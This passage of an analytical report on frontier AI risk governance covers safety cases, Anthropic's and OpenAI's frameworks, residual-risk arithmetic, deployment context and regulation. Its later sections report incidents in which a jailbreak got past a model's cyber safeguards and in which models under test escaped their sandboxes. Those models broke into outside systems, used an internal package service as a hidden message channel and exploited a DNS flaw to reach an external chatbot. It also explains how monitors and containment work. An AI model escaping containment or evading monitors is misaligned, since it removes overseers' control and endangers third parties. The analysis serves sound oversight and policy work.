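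Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In industries such as aerospace, engineers build the case from the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished, and they justify release largely on the grounds that tests found no problems. They point out that engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe to use, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Their criticism supports giving more credit to protections that developers build in early, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, than to a filter added shortly before launch, but it does not quantify the credit for either.

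### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for Claude Opus 4, which it could not show to be below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 was a set of deployment and security requirements in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force. It applied to models that could significantly assist people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stood in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

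Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the protections as a precaution while it continued testing. It kept the option of withdrawing them if the results were reassuring. The company had begun preparing the safeguards after the previous model showed some improvement on the same kinds of task, so they were ready when the doubt arose. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 standard.

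Anthropic's safeguards had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, it had to map the threats, build several layers of defence and test them with red teams. It had to show that it would find and repair breaches promptly, and decide in advance what evidence would indicate that the risk was still acceptable. It also needed criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted version, and documents showing that the model would meet the same standard on partners' platforms.

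The central layer was a set of classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Slower, more accurate monitors reviewed traffic afterwards. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking. The plan thus combined all three of OpenAI's claims.

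Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that would get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field, and did not try to block every harmful answer. Its experts thought AI would contribute to these weapons mostly by helping with long processes that involve repeated questions, so a single leaked fact would matter little. If they are right about how attackers would use the model, testing for universal jailbreaks is more relevant to actual harm than counting refused requests.

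Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently. Anthropic set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, arguing that these depend on how well it monitors use and how fast it responds. The reasoning is sound, since a weak filter that staff repair in a day may be safer than a strong one that stays broken for a month. But an outsider cannot tell from the standard whether safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attempts would pass. The problem is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, a company in effect accepts whatever risk remains after the mitigations it chooses.

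Anthropic judged that it had met the standard. Its testing and bounty had revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had found remedies for them. The real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering whether to extend the classifiers.

The security half of ASL-3 affects the chance that every safeguard fails at once. It was meant to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists and most other thieves. It was not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups of similar strength, because the company expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This reasoning applies to a state that uses the stolen model itself, but not to one that leaks the weights or passes them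 to people who would benefit much more.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels in 2026

Under version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic began to publish Risk Reports, expected every three to six months, that assess its safeguards and security together with its models' capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it evaluated under this version. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, Anthropic now puts less weight on deciding whether a model has a particular capability and more on the overall risk.

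The wording of later conclusions reflects the change. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". This is a claim about residual risk, so it would no longer hold if the mitigations failed. Anthropic also reported that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly found the model no more capable overall than an earlier one, Claude Fable 5.

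Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, covers the ability to help with known weapons, which Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4. By September 2026, it treated several models as having this ability. For example, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

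A developer that presumes a model has the capability is no longer tempted to argue that the model falls just short of the level. But safety then depends more on the safeguards, and reusing them is safe only if they are still strong enough for the new model. In the running example, if a successor were twice as helpful to attackers, safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would leave a risk of T instead of 0.5 T, with no margin for error. The developer would also need to check that the safeguards still stopped 99 per cent of attempts.

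Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A capability threshold alone could not justify treating the two differently, because the model is the same.

Anthropic still tests whether each leading model has reached CB-2, the threshold for help at the level of expert researchers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, this threshold focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing until Anthropic reworded it in version 3.3 of its policy. It now requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on the wording alone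 it looks like a higher bar, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best specialist.

The tests for CB-2 have not kept pace with the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says the most recent new automated test for this level that its reviewers know of is a task introduced with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. They urge Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. A mistake about CB-2 would matter most for Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 to limit the damage.

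## How deployment context changes the decision

A developer with imperfect safeguards can also reduce risk by limiting who has access to the model, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos 5. In the running example's notation, this changes d, the deployment context, but not the model's capability. Five features of the context matter most, and each affects risk differently.

Who the *users* are determines how many people will attempt an attack. Their *access* determines which safeguards they can remove. Someone with the weights, unlike someone with only a chat window, can retrain the model. *Tools* can change what the model is capable of. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that can complete the whole synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. The same model could not do that from a chat window. The *purpose*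 affects how much harm an error does, since a wrong number matters more in a drug dose than in a film review. *Reversibility* determines how long the effects of a mistake last.

Reversibility is easy to overlook because an annual risk figure does not reflect it. In the invented example, the model without safeguards adds a risk of 0.005 a year. Suppose the developer hosts the model with safeguards, finds after a month that they have failed completely, and withdraws it. The chance of a successful attack during that month is about 0.0004. If the developer had published the weights, the risk would continue for as long as people kept copies, and the cumulative risk over ten years would approach 0.05.

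### One model, three releases

The invented model can fall on either side of the tolerance, T, without any change to the model. It adds 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success in every row of this table:

| Release | Serious attempts a year | Share of attempts that safeguards stop | Added risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 50 | None | 0.005 (50 T) |
| Hosted, open to the public | 50 | 99% | 0.00005 (0.5 T) |
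| Vetted partners only | 0.1 | None | 0.00001 (0.1 T) |

In this example, giving vetted partners the model without safeguards carries a fifth of the risk of giving the public a well-protected one. That result depends on the estimate of 0.1 attempts a year, which is harder to check than anything about the model. The developer might reach that estimate by assuming that 1,000 people at the partner organisations have access and that 1 in 10,000 of them would attempt an attack each year. If the developer later admits 20,000 people of the same kind, attempts rise to 2 a year and the risk to 2 T, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. The developer may see the expansion as a purely commercial decision.

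Vetting also does nothing about stolen copies. If q is the chance that the weights leak for the year and attempts go back to 50, the expected risk is

[(1 − q) × 0.1 + q × 50] × T,

which exceeds T once q is above about 1.8 per cent. A developer that relies on a short customer list therefore still needs very good security.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical and limited access to a small group of vetted customers. Giving them access had clear benefits, since OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised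 security work. Trust-based access has the least evidence of any safeguard claim, so each extension should prompt a new estimate of how many attempts at misuse to expect.

### Open weights

When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it could not rely on refusals, filters or account bans, so it had to estimate what the models could do after an attacker modified them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, belongs to the most demanding grade of elicitation.

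OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They also let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's closed models.

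The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level in both subjects. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased the capabilities available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This design suits the decision because it excludes safeguards that an attacker could remove. In the invented example, an open-weights model passes only if it adds no more than 2 in a million to each attempt's chance of success, and the developer must show this after doing its best to make the model dangerous. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so the tests may have overstated what they could do with gpt-oss at the time.

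The tests are a weaker guide to risk in later years, when better software and cheaper training may have made the same weights more dangerous. Suppose a developer publishes a model whose risk is 0.5 T, and better methods double its usefulness to attackers every year. The risk reaches T after one year and 8 T after four, and the developer can do nothing except warn people. The developer also couldn't count on safeguards inside the weights to slow this increase, since the UK AI Security Institute had seen little progress on them by the end of 2025. This is the best argument for the wide margin that Raman and colleagues recommend for open weights. Even a thorough test at release can't show how large that margin should be without a forecast of how much elicitation will improve.

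### Why Fable 5 disappeared for three weeks

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes Fable as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos. Anthropic released Fable to the public but gave only approved organisations access to Mythos, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was using the second and third rows of the table at once.

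Three days later Anthropic withdrew both models. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbroken model identified certain software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

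The government had ordered a narrower deployment context, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* quotes it, so it suspended the models for everyone. A developer that wants to be able to restrict a model to certain people needs to have a way of identifying them before an emergency occurs.

It is hard to judge whether the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic received no details of the government's concern. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that red teams, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the public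 evidence does not contradict it.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is also less reassuring in cybersecurity than in biology, where one leaked answer matters little. A single working exploit for widely used software could do serious damage within hours. The flaws shown in the demonstration were apparently much less serious, but the government had to consider what else the same technique might produce. The downside of acting cautiously was also limited, because Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it back on.

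The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lacsina points out in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. Anthropic had added a classifier that detects requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that still answers them but is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that some legitimate coding and debugging requests also go to the weaker model.

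The company reported that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. That figure covers only one technique, so it isn't b, the share of all attempts that the safeguards stop. In the running example, suppose the safeguards leave a risk of 0.5 T, and a tenth of that comes from one known technique. Blocking 99 per cent of its uses lowers the total only to about 0.45 T, provided the attackers don't switch to another technique.

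Anthropic objected that no company could release a frontier model if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. It proposed a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a scale would be most useful if it linked each grade to a change in deployment context agreed beforehand, such as closing new accounts or removing a tool. In June, the only available response was to withdraw the model from everyone.

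Closing access would not have worked for every model involved. Anthropic's tests found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Earlier versions in that Chinese series were released with open weights, which no government can recall.

### Inside the company

A model can do serious harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they got past the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises OpenAI's account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the AI agents apart, but they used an internal service for distributing software packages as a message board and as a route to the internet. Most of the activity came from a research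 model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A threshold that applied only to releases would not have covered that model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework went further, covering important agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour originating in the model itself, before large-scale internal deployment. But a test may not count as a deployment.

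Tests of unmitigated capability are themselves a risky context, because the model no longer refuses requests and, in cybersecurity tests, evaluators tell it to attack a target. The remaining protection comes mostly from the isolation of the test environment, and a more capable model is more likely to find a gap in it. Guidance that recommends measuring capability with safeguards off should therefore also require containment.

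The running example also needs adjusting, because people make all 50 of its yearly attempts. Inside a developer, the model itself may make the attempts, and it can make many more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a million agent sessions a year, the model tries to leave its sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs) in one of every 1,000 sessions, and the sandbox stops 99.9 per cent of those attempts. The model would still escape once a year on average, even though a sandbox that good would probably stop every attempt in a test of 200.

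By August 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail.

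During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It does not think it can yet depend on alignment alone, which means training a model to act as its developers intend. It trains frontier models without internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, and has groups of its strongest models try to break out.

Another escape tested these protections on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that stops a research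 model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps only after somebody gives the order, and the September delay came between detection and shutdown. OpenAI now describes an automatic shutdown that addresses that delay more directly by halting a task when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. It relies less on containment at this stage and more on alignment, classifiers like those in its public products, and monitoring for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere. Before internal deployment, it tests the model's behaviour partly by replaying records of work with Codex, its coding assistant.

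External deployment exposes the model to people who want to use it to cause harm. For these deployments, OpenAI runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and investigates suspicious users retrospectively, which lets it connect evidence from several accounts.

OpenAI gives good reasons to doubt that risk rises through these stages as the number of users grows. A model in research has not finished its safety training, and it may work in far larger groups than any customer would assemble. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A research model also takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. A developer that ranked contexts by the number of users would therefore apply its weakest safeguards to research models, which are its least predictable.

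Outsiders can see even less of this context than they can of a public release. OpenAI has begun to give them more access, although not entirely by choice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". OpenAI then announced agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. If regulators adopted that rule, developers would need to justify the risk long before they asked permission to release anything.

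### High-stakes sectors

Some uses call for caution even when nobody intends harm and the model works normally. Raman and colleagues propose "purpose limitation" for areas such as healthcare and lending, which means that regulators could forbid using AI models for particular purposes before the risk reaches a critical level if risk estimates are very uncertain. Their precedents are the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices and the uses that a 2024 White House framework ruled out for national security agencies.

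Unlike a capability threshold, the proposal restricts a use and leaves the model available for everything else. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a model with even the lowest level of risk for privacy breaches may be unsuitable for handling sensitive health or voter information but acceptable in other sectors.

The same evidence about a model can be enough for one deployment but not for another. In a hypothetical case, evaluators estimate that a model exposes a customer's or patient's record about once in 100,000 requests, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. A shop and a hospital each expect a million requests a year, so each could expose between 1 and 100 records a year. The shop may accept 100 leaked shopping lists. The hospital may accept one leaked diagnosis a year but not 100, so under purpose limitation it would have to wait for a better estimate.

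If a regulator bans a use because the evidence is poor, nobody can gather better evidence from that use. Small supervised trials would help, such as a hospital using the model on old records that contain no real names. Regulators would also need to say what evidence would end the ban, or a temporary precaution could last indefinitely.

Purpose limitation depends on knowing what a model will be used for, and its developer often doesn't know. A hospital that buys an AI product has to tell its regulator what the product is for, but a clerk can paste patient notes into a general chatbot without telling anyone. The rule is therefore easier to enforce against hospitals and lenders than against the developers of general models. It offers hardly any protection against weapons, because an attacker would not declare the purpose. Raman and colleagues would keep frontier developers, rather than the businesses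 that build on their models, responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events.

### When a new context needs a new decision

A risk assessment applies only to the release it describes. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. An existing model may therefore need new testing if OpenAI offers fine-tuning access, publishes the weights, or adds significant features that mean the old report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

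OpenAI also covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. Otherwise, a model derived from one that fell below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. This seems sensible for a quick copy of a weak model, as long as the copy stays in a similar context. But a small model can run on hardware the developer does not control, which may matter more than a slight loss of ability.

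These examples are all changes OpenAI makes to its own product, but other people can also change the deployment context. An outside programmer may publish software that makes the model much better at hacking, or a terrorist group may take an interest in biology. A service may also grow from 1,000 vetted users to 20,000 without any new feature. OpenAI's governance framework states only that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, using evidence from monitoring and serious incidents.

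Recording the assumptions about context in the release decision would be more reliable. For the vetted version of the invented model, the developer might record that it expects 0.1 attempts a year, that no customer holds a copy of the weights, and that it can withdraw access within an hour. Risk reaches T at one attempt a year, so the developer might require a new decision at 0.3. Since it can't observe attempts directly, it would need a substitute measure, such as a limit of 3,000 people with access. Anyone who wanted to exceed that limit would then have to request a new assessment, even if no one saw the expansion as a safety question.

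Changes that widen access deserve more scrutiny than changes that narrow it, and irreversible changes deserve the most. A developer can open a hosted model to the public and later restrict it to vetted partners again, but it can't take back published weights, so it should first learn as much as possible from the hosted version. Even then, a year of hosted use without incidents would mainly show that the safeguards and account checks had worked, and the open version would have neither.

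### Putting the environment into the red line

The companies discussed so far mostly set a threshold on capability and consider the deployment context afterwards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, consider context from the start. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) analyses each danger by its deployment environment (where and how someone uses the model), its threat source (whoever or whatever would cause the harm, which may be the model itself) and the capability that enables it. Its red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model may be approaching one.

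A model below both lines is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. For a model in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control the deployment. For a model in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in July 2025 and found none in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

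Analysing the three factors together helps because it accounts for models that are dangerous only in certain settings. If the red line were set at the running example's tolerance, the invented model would be far past it with open weights and well short of it with vetted partners. A developer would also have to specify which threat it assumed, such as 50 amateurs or one well-funded group, and critics could dispute that choice.

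The objection is that a developer can neither predict the deployment context nor keep it fixed. Customers build products the developer did not foresee, and people share accounts. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, and OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test. If a red line depends on the environment, a developer can also avoid crossing it by describing a safer environment than the one where its model will be used. Outsiders would have to take much of that description on trust.

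This objection is strong when the context exists only as an intention. A clause in the terms of service that forbids weapons work should not lower the estimated risk, because the people it is aimed at will ignore it. The objection is much weaker when the developer enforces a limit and can detect when it fails. A hosted model is harder to retrain than a published one, and a customer who needs a physical security key is harder to impersonate than one who needs only a password. As with the wall around a chemical tank, a developer could count a restriction on users or tools towards a lower risk estimate if it had tested whether attackers, or the model, could get around it.

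The developer should use a deliberately high estimate for features of the context that nobody controls, such as how many people want to commit mass murder. It should also publish the estimate so that intelligence agencies can correct it if they know it is too low.

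## Residual risk: estimating it and deciding whether to accept it

A developer can calculate the residual risk once it has estimated how many people would attempt an attack, how much its model would help them and how many of them its safeguards would stop. In the running example, the residual risk is R(c, s, d), the yearly likelihood of a stated harm from one particular release. The unmitigated risk, R(c, 0, d), is the same likelihood without safeguards. For the invented model, hosted and open to the public, the residual risk is 0.5 T and the unmitigated risk is 50 T. The public also faces the other 49.5 T whenever the safeguards fail.

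A list of known limitations is not an estimate of residual risk, because readers cannot tell from it whether the remaining risk is well below the tolerance or well above it. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI asks its staff for both. Their report on a model's safeguards should assess the residual risk of severe harm and separately note any limitations of the information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. That gap makes any estimate of the risk less certain but does not show whether the risk is high or low. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra could do something harmful before its monitor intervenes, which is part of the residual risk itself.

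### Best estimates, upper bounds and margins

The figure of 0.5 T is a point estimate, meaning a single best guess. It is the product of three numbers that nobody would know exactly: the attempts a year, the model's help with each, and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure that each true value lies within a factor of three of its guess, in either direction, and that the three errors are independent. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of ln R is

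√3 × (ln 3 ÷ 1.96) ≈ 0.97,

and the single figure becomes a range:

| Way of stating the invented residual risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Median (the true risk is as likely to be above as below) | 0.5 T |
| Mean | 0.8 T |
| 95th percentile | 2.5 T |
| All three inputs at the top of their ranges | 13.5 T |

The mean is higher than the median because the risk cannot fall below zero but could be several times the point estimate. The true risk has about a 24 per cent chance of exceeding T, even though the point estimate is half of T.

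A developer that cared only about expected harm would compare the mean with T. If it thinks the yearly chance of an attack might be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000, it should act on the average of the two, weighted by how plausible each is. Reporting only the median or the most likely value would therefore understate the risk. The invented model's mean risk is within T, but its 95th percentile exceeds it.

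The case for using the upper bound depends mostly on who makes the estimates. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to make each estimate too low, and a team that is too optimistic about its filters may also be too optimistic about attackers. If the three errors were perfectly correlated, the 95th percentile would be about 8 T instead of 2.5 T. But keeping the upper bound within T would be difficult even with independent errors. The developer would need safeguards that stop 99.6 per cent of attempts, and it is hard to distinguish 99 per cent from 90 with current tests. In practice, the developer would have to restrict the release or delay it.

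An upper bound covers only the uncertainty that the developer has included in its estimate. For instance, OpenAI asks its staff to address all plausible *known* routes to severe harm, but an attacker may find another. A margin of safety allows for such omissions. With a margin of 2, the developer would release the model only if its estimate were no more than T/2. It would also have to specify which estimate the margin applies to, since a margin of 2 on the 95th percentile requires a median of about a tenth of T.

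A developer cannot rely on experience to check its estimate of residual risk, because the harm is so rare. Even if every safeguard on the hypothetical model had failed on the first day, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of ten years without an extra attack. Waiting for a catastrophe would mean correcting the estimate too late, so the developer has to watch for precursors such as new jailbreaks, or banned users who return under other names.

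### Ten models at half the limit

If a company releases ten models, each with a residual risk of 0.5 T, all ten pass, but together they expose the public to a risk of 5 T.

How much the risks add up depends on what attackers do after one model's safeguards stop them. Suppose each of the 50 attackers tries all ten models, and each model's safeguards independently stop 99 per cent of them. About 9.6 per cent of attackers will then get help from at least one model, and the total is 4.8 T. If each attacker tries one model and gives up, the total stays at 0.5 T however many models there are. It also stays at 0.5 T if the safeguards are so alike that anyone who fails against one fails against all. With identical safeguards, though, one published jailbreak would work on all ten models.

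OpenAI assesses residual risk one deployment at a time, so it matters what counts as one deployment when a company can have many involving closely related models. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had extended the same system card to cover two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a line of always-on agents called dots, which run on Astra. If each deployment had its own risk tolerance, the total permitted risk would grow with every product.

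A limit on everything a company has in use seems better. It would give the company a reason to retire old models with weak safeguards to make room for new ones. It would also require the company to add up different routes to the same harm, such as misuse by a customer and an attack the model starts by itself. American rocket regulators made a similar change when they replaced three separate limits with one for all hazards combined.

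The same problem arises across companies. Ten companies that each stay within T could together expose the public to 10 T, and no company can fix that alone. A government could set a total and divide it among companies, but it would have to decide how much to reserve for those that don't yet exist. Without such a total, each company should at least set its own limit well below what society would accept from the whole industry.

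### Who accepts the risk

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make a decision without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision and ask for information, and the board can reverse it. This is a useful check on a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but for open weights the board would have to act before the release.

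The executive who accepts the risk also answers for the company's revenue, and the people who would suffer the harm have no say. Outsiders cannot tell how confident the executive has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, prefers the structure of the April 2025 version to its predecessor's, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. Under that wording, an executive could approve a release whether 60 or 99 per cent sure that the safeguards are sufficient.

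Anthropic's Risk Reports show more of the reasoning and are well suited to adding up the risk from several models. They matter more now that Anthropic has loosened its earlier pledge to pause. But when Anthropic concludes that a catastrophic risk is "low", it doesn't give a number, so readers can follow its reasoning but can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

The EU and California have each brought part of this process under public rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, as published in July 2025, signatories agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. They must base these tiers on model capabilities and may add other measures, such as a model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any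 the model has reached. A developer whose model had reached the top of its scale, as Astra did in cybersecurity, would therefore have to add a higher tier.

Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must apply a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, errors such as poor elicitation, and safeguards that attackers get around or that stop working. In the running example, these are growth in c, errors in measuring c, and failure of s. Signatories may proceed only if they find both the individual risks and the model's overall risk acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise, but it requires companies to explain more of their reasoning. The companies still choose the tiers and the size of the margin, but they must send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office.

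California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they apply mitigations, and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate before they deploy a model or use it extensively internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not set an acceptable likelihood for such an incident. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek penalties if they do not.

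California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The state can therefore enforce the threshold a company sets, but the company may change that threshold when a model approaches it. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. Three months later, one of its models became a test of the company's Preparedness Framework.

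### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's framework requires development to halt at the Critical level until the company has specified a safeguard standard for that level. Astra made this rule relevant before OpenAI had updated the framework, which it had expected to do by then.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It tightened its security controls, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It then paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet those controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework used the word "halt" rather than "slow".

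On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while others had met the new requirements and continued. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

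OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. The evidence was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI reports that its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and it adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the Critical threshold refers to hardened targets, OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra fell short, but it did not.

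### What OpenAI specified, and when

OpenAI said in its announcement of 1 September that safeguards for a model like Astra had to robustly prevent malicious users from developing new exploits for well-protected critical systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without authorisation, both inside the company and after release. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release.

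These requirements are the closest thing to a Critical standard that OpenAI published before the launch. They cover two routes to harm and set out what the safeguards must do about each, but they contain no pass mark. The announcement doesn't specify what share of attacks the safeguards had to stop or how quickly a monitor had to react.

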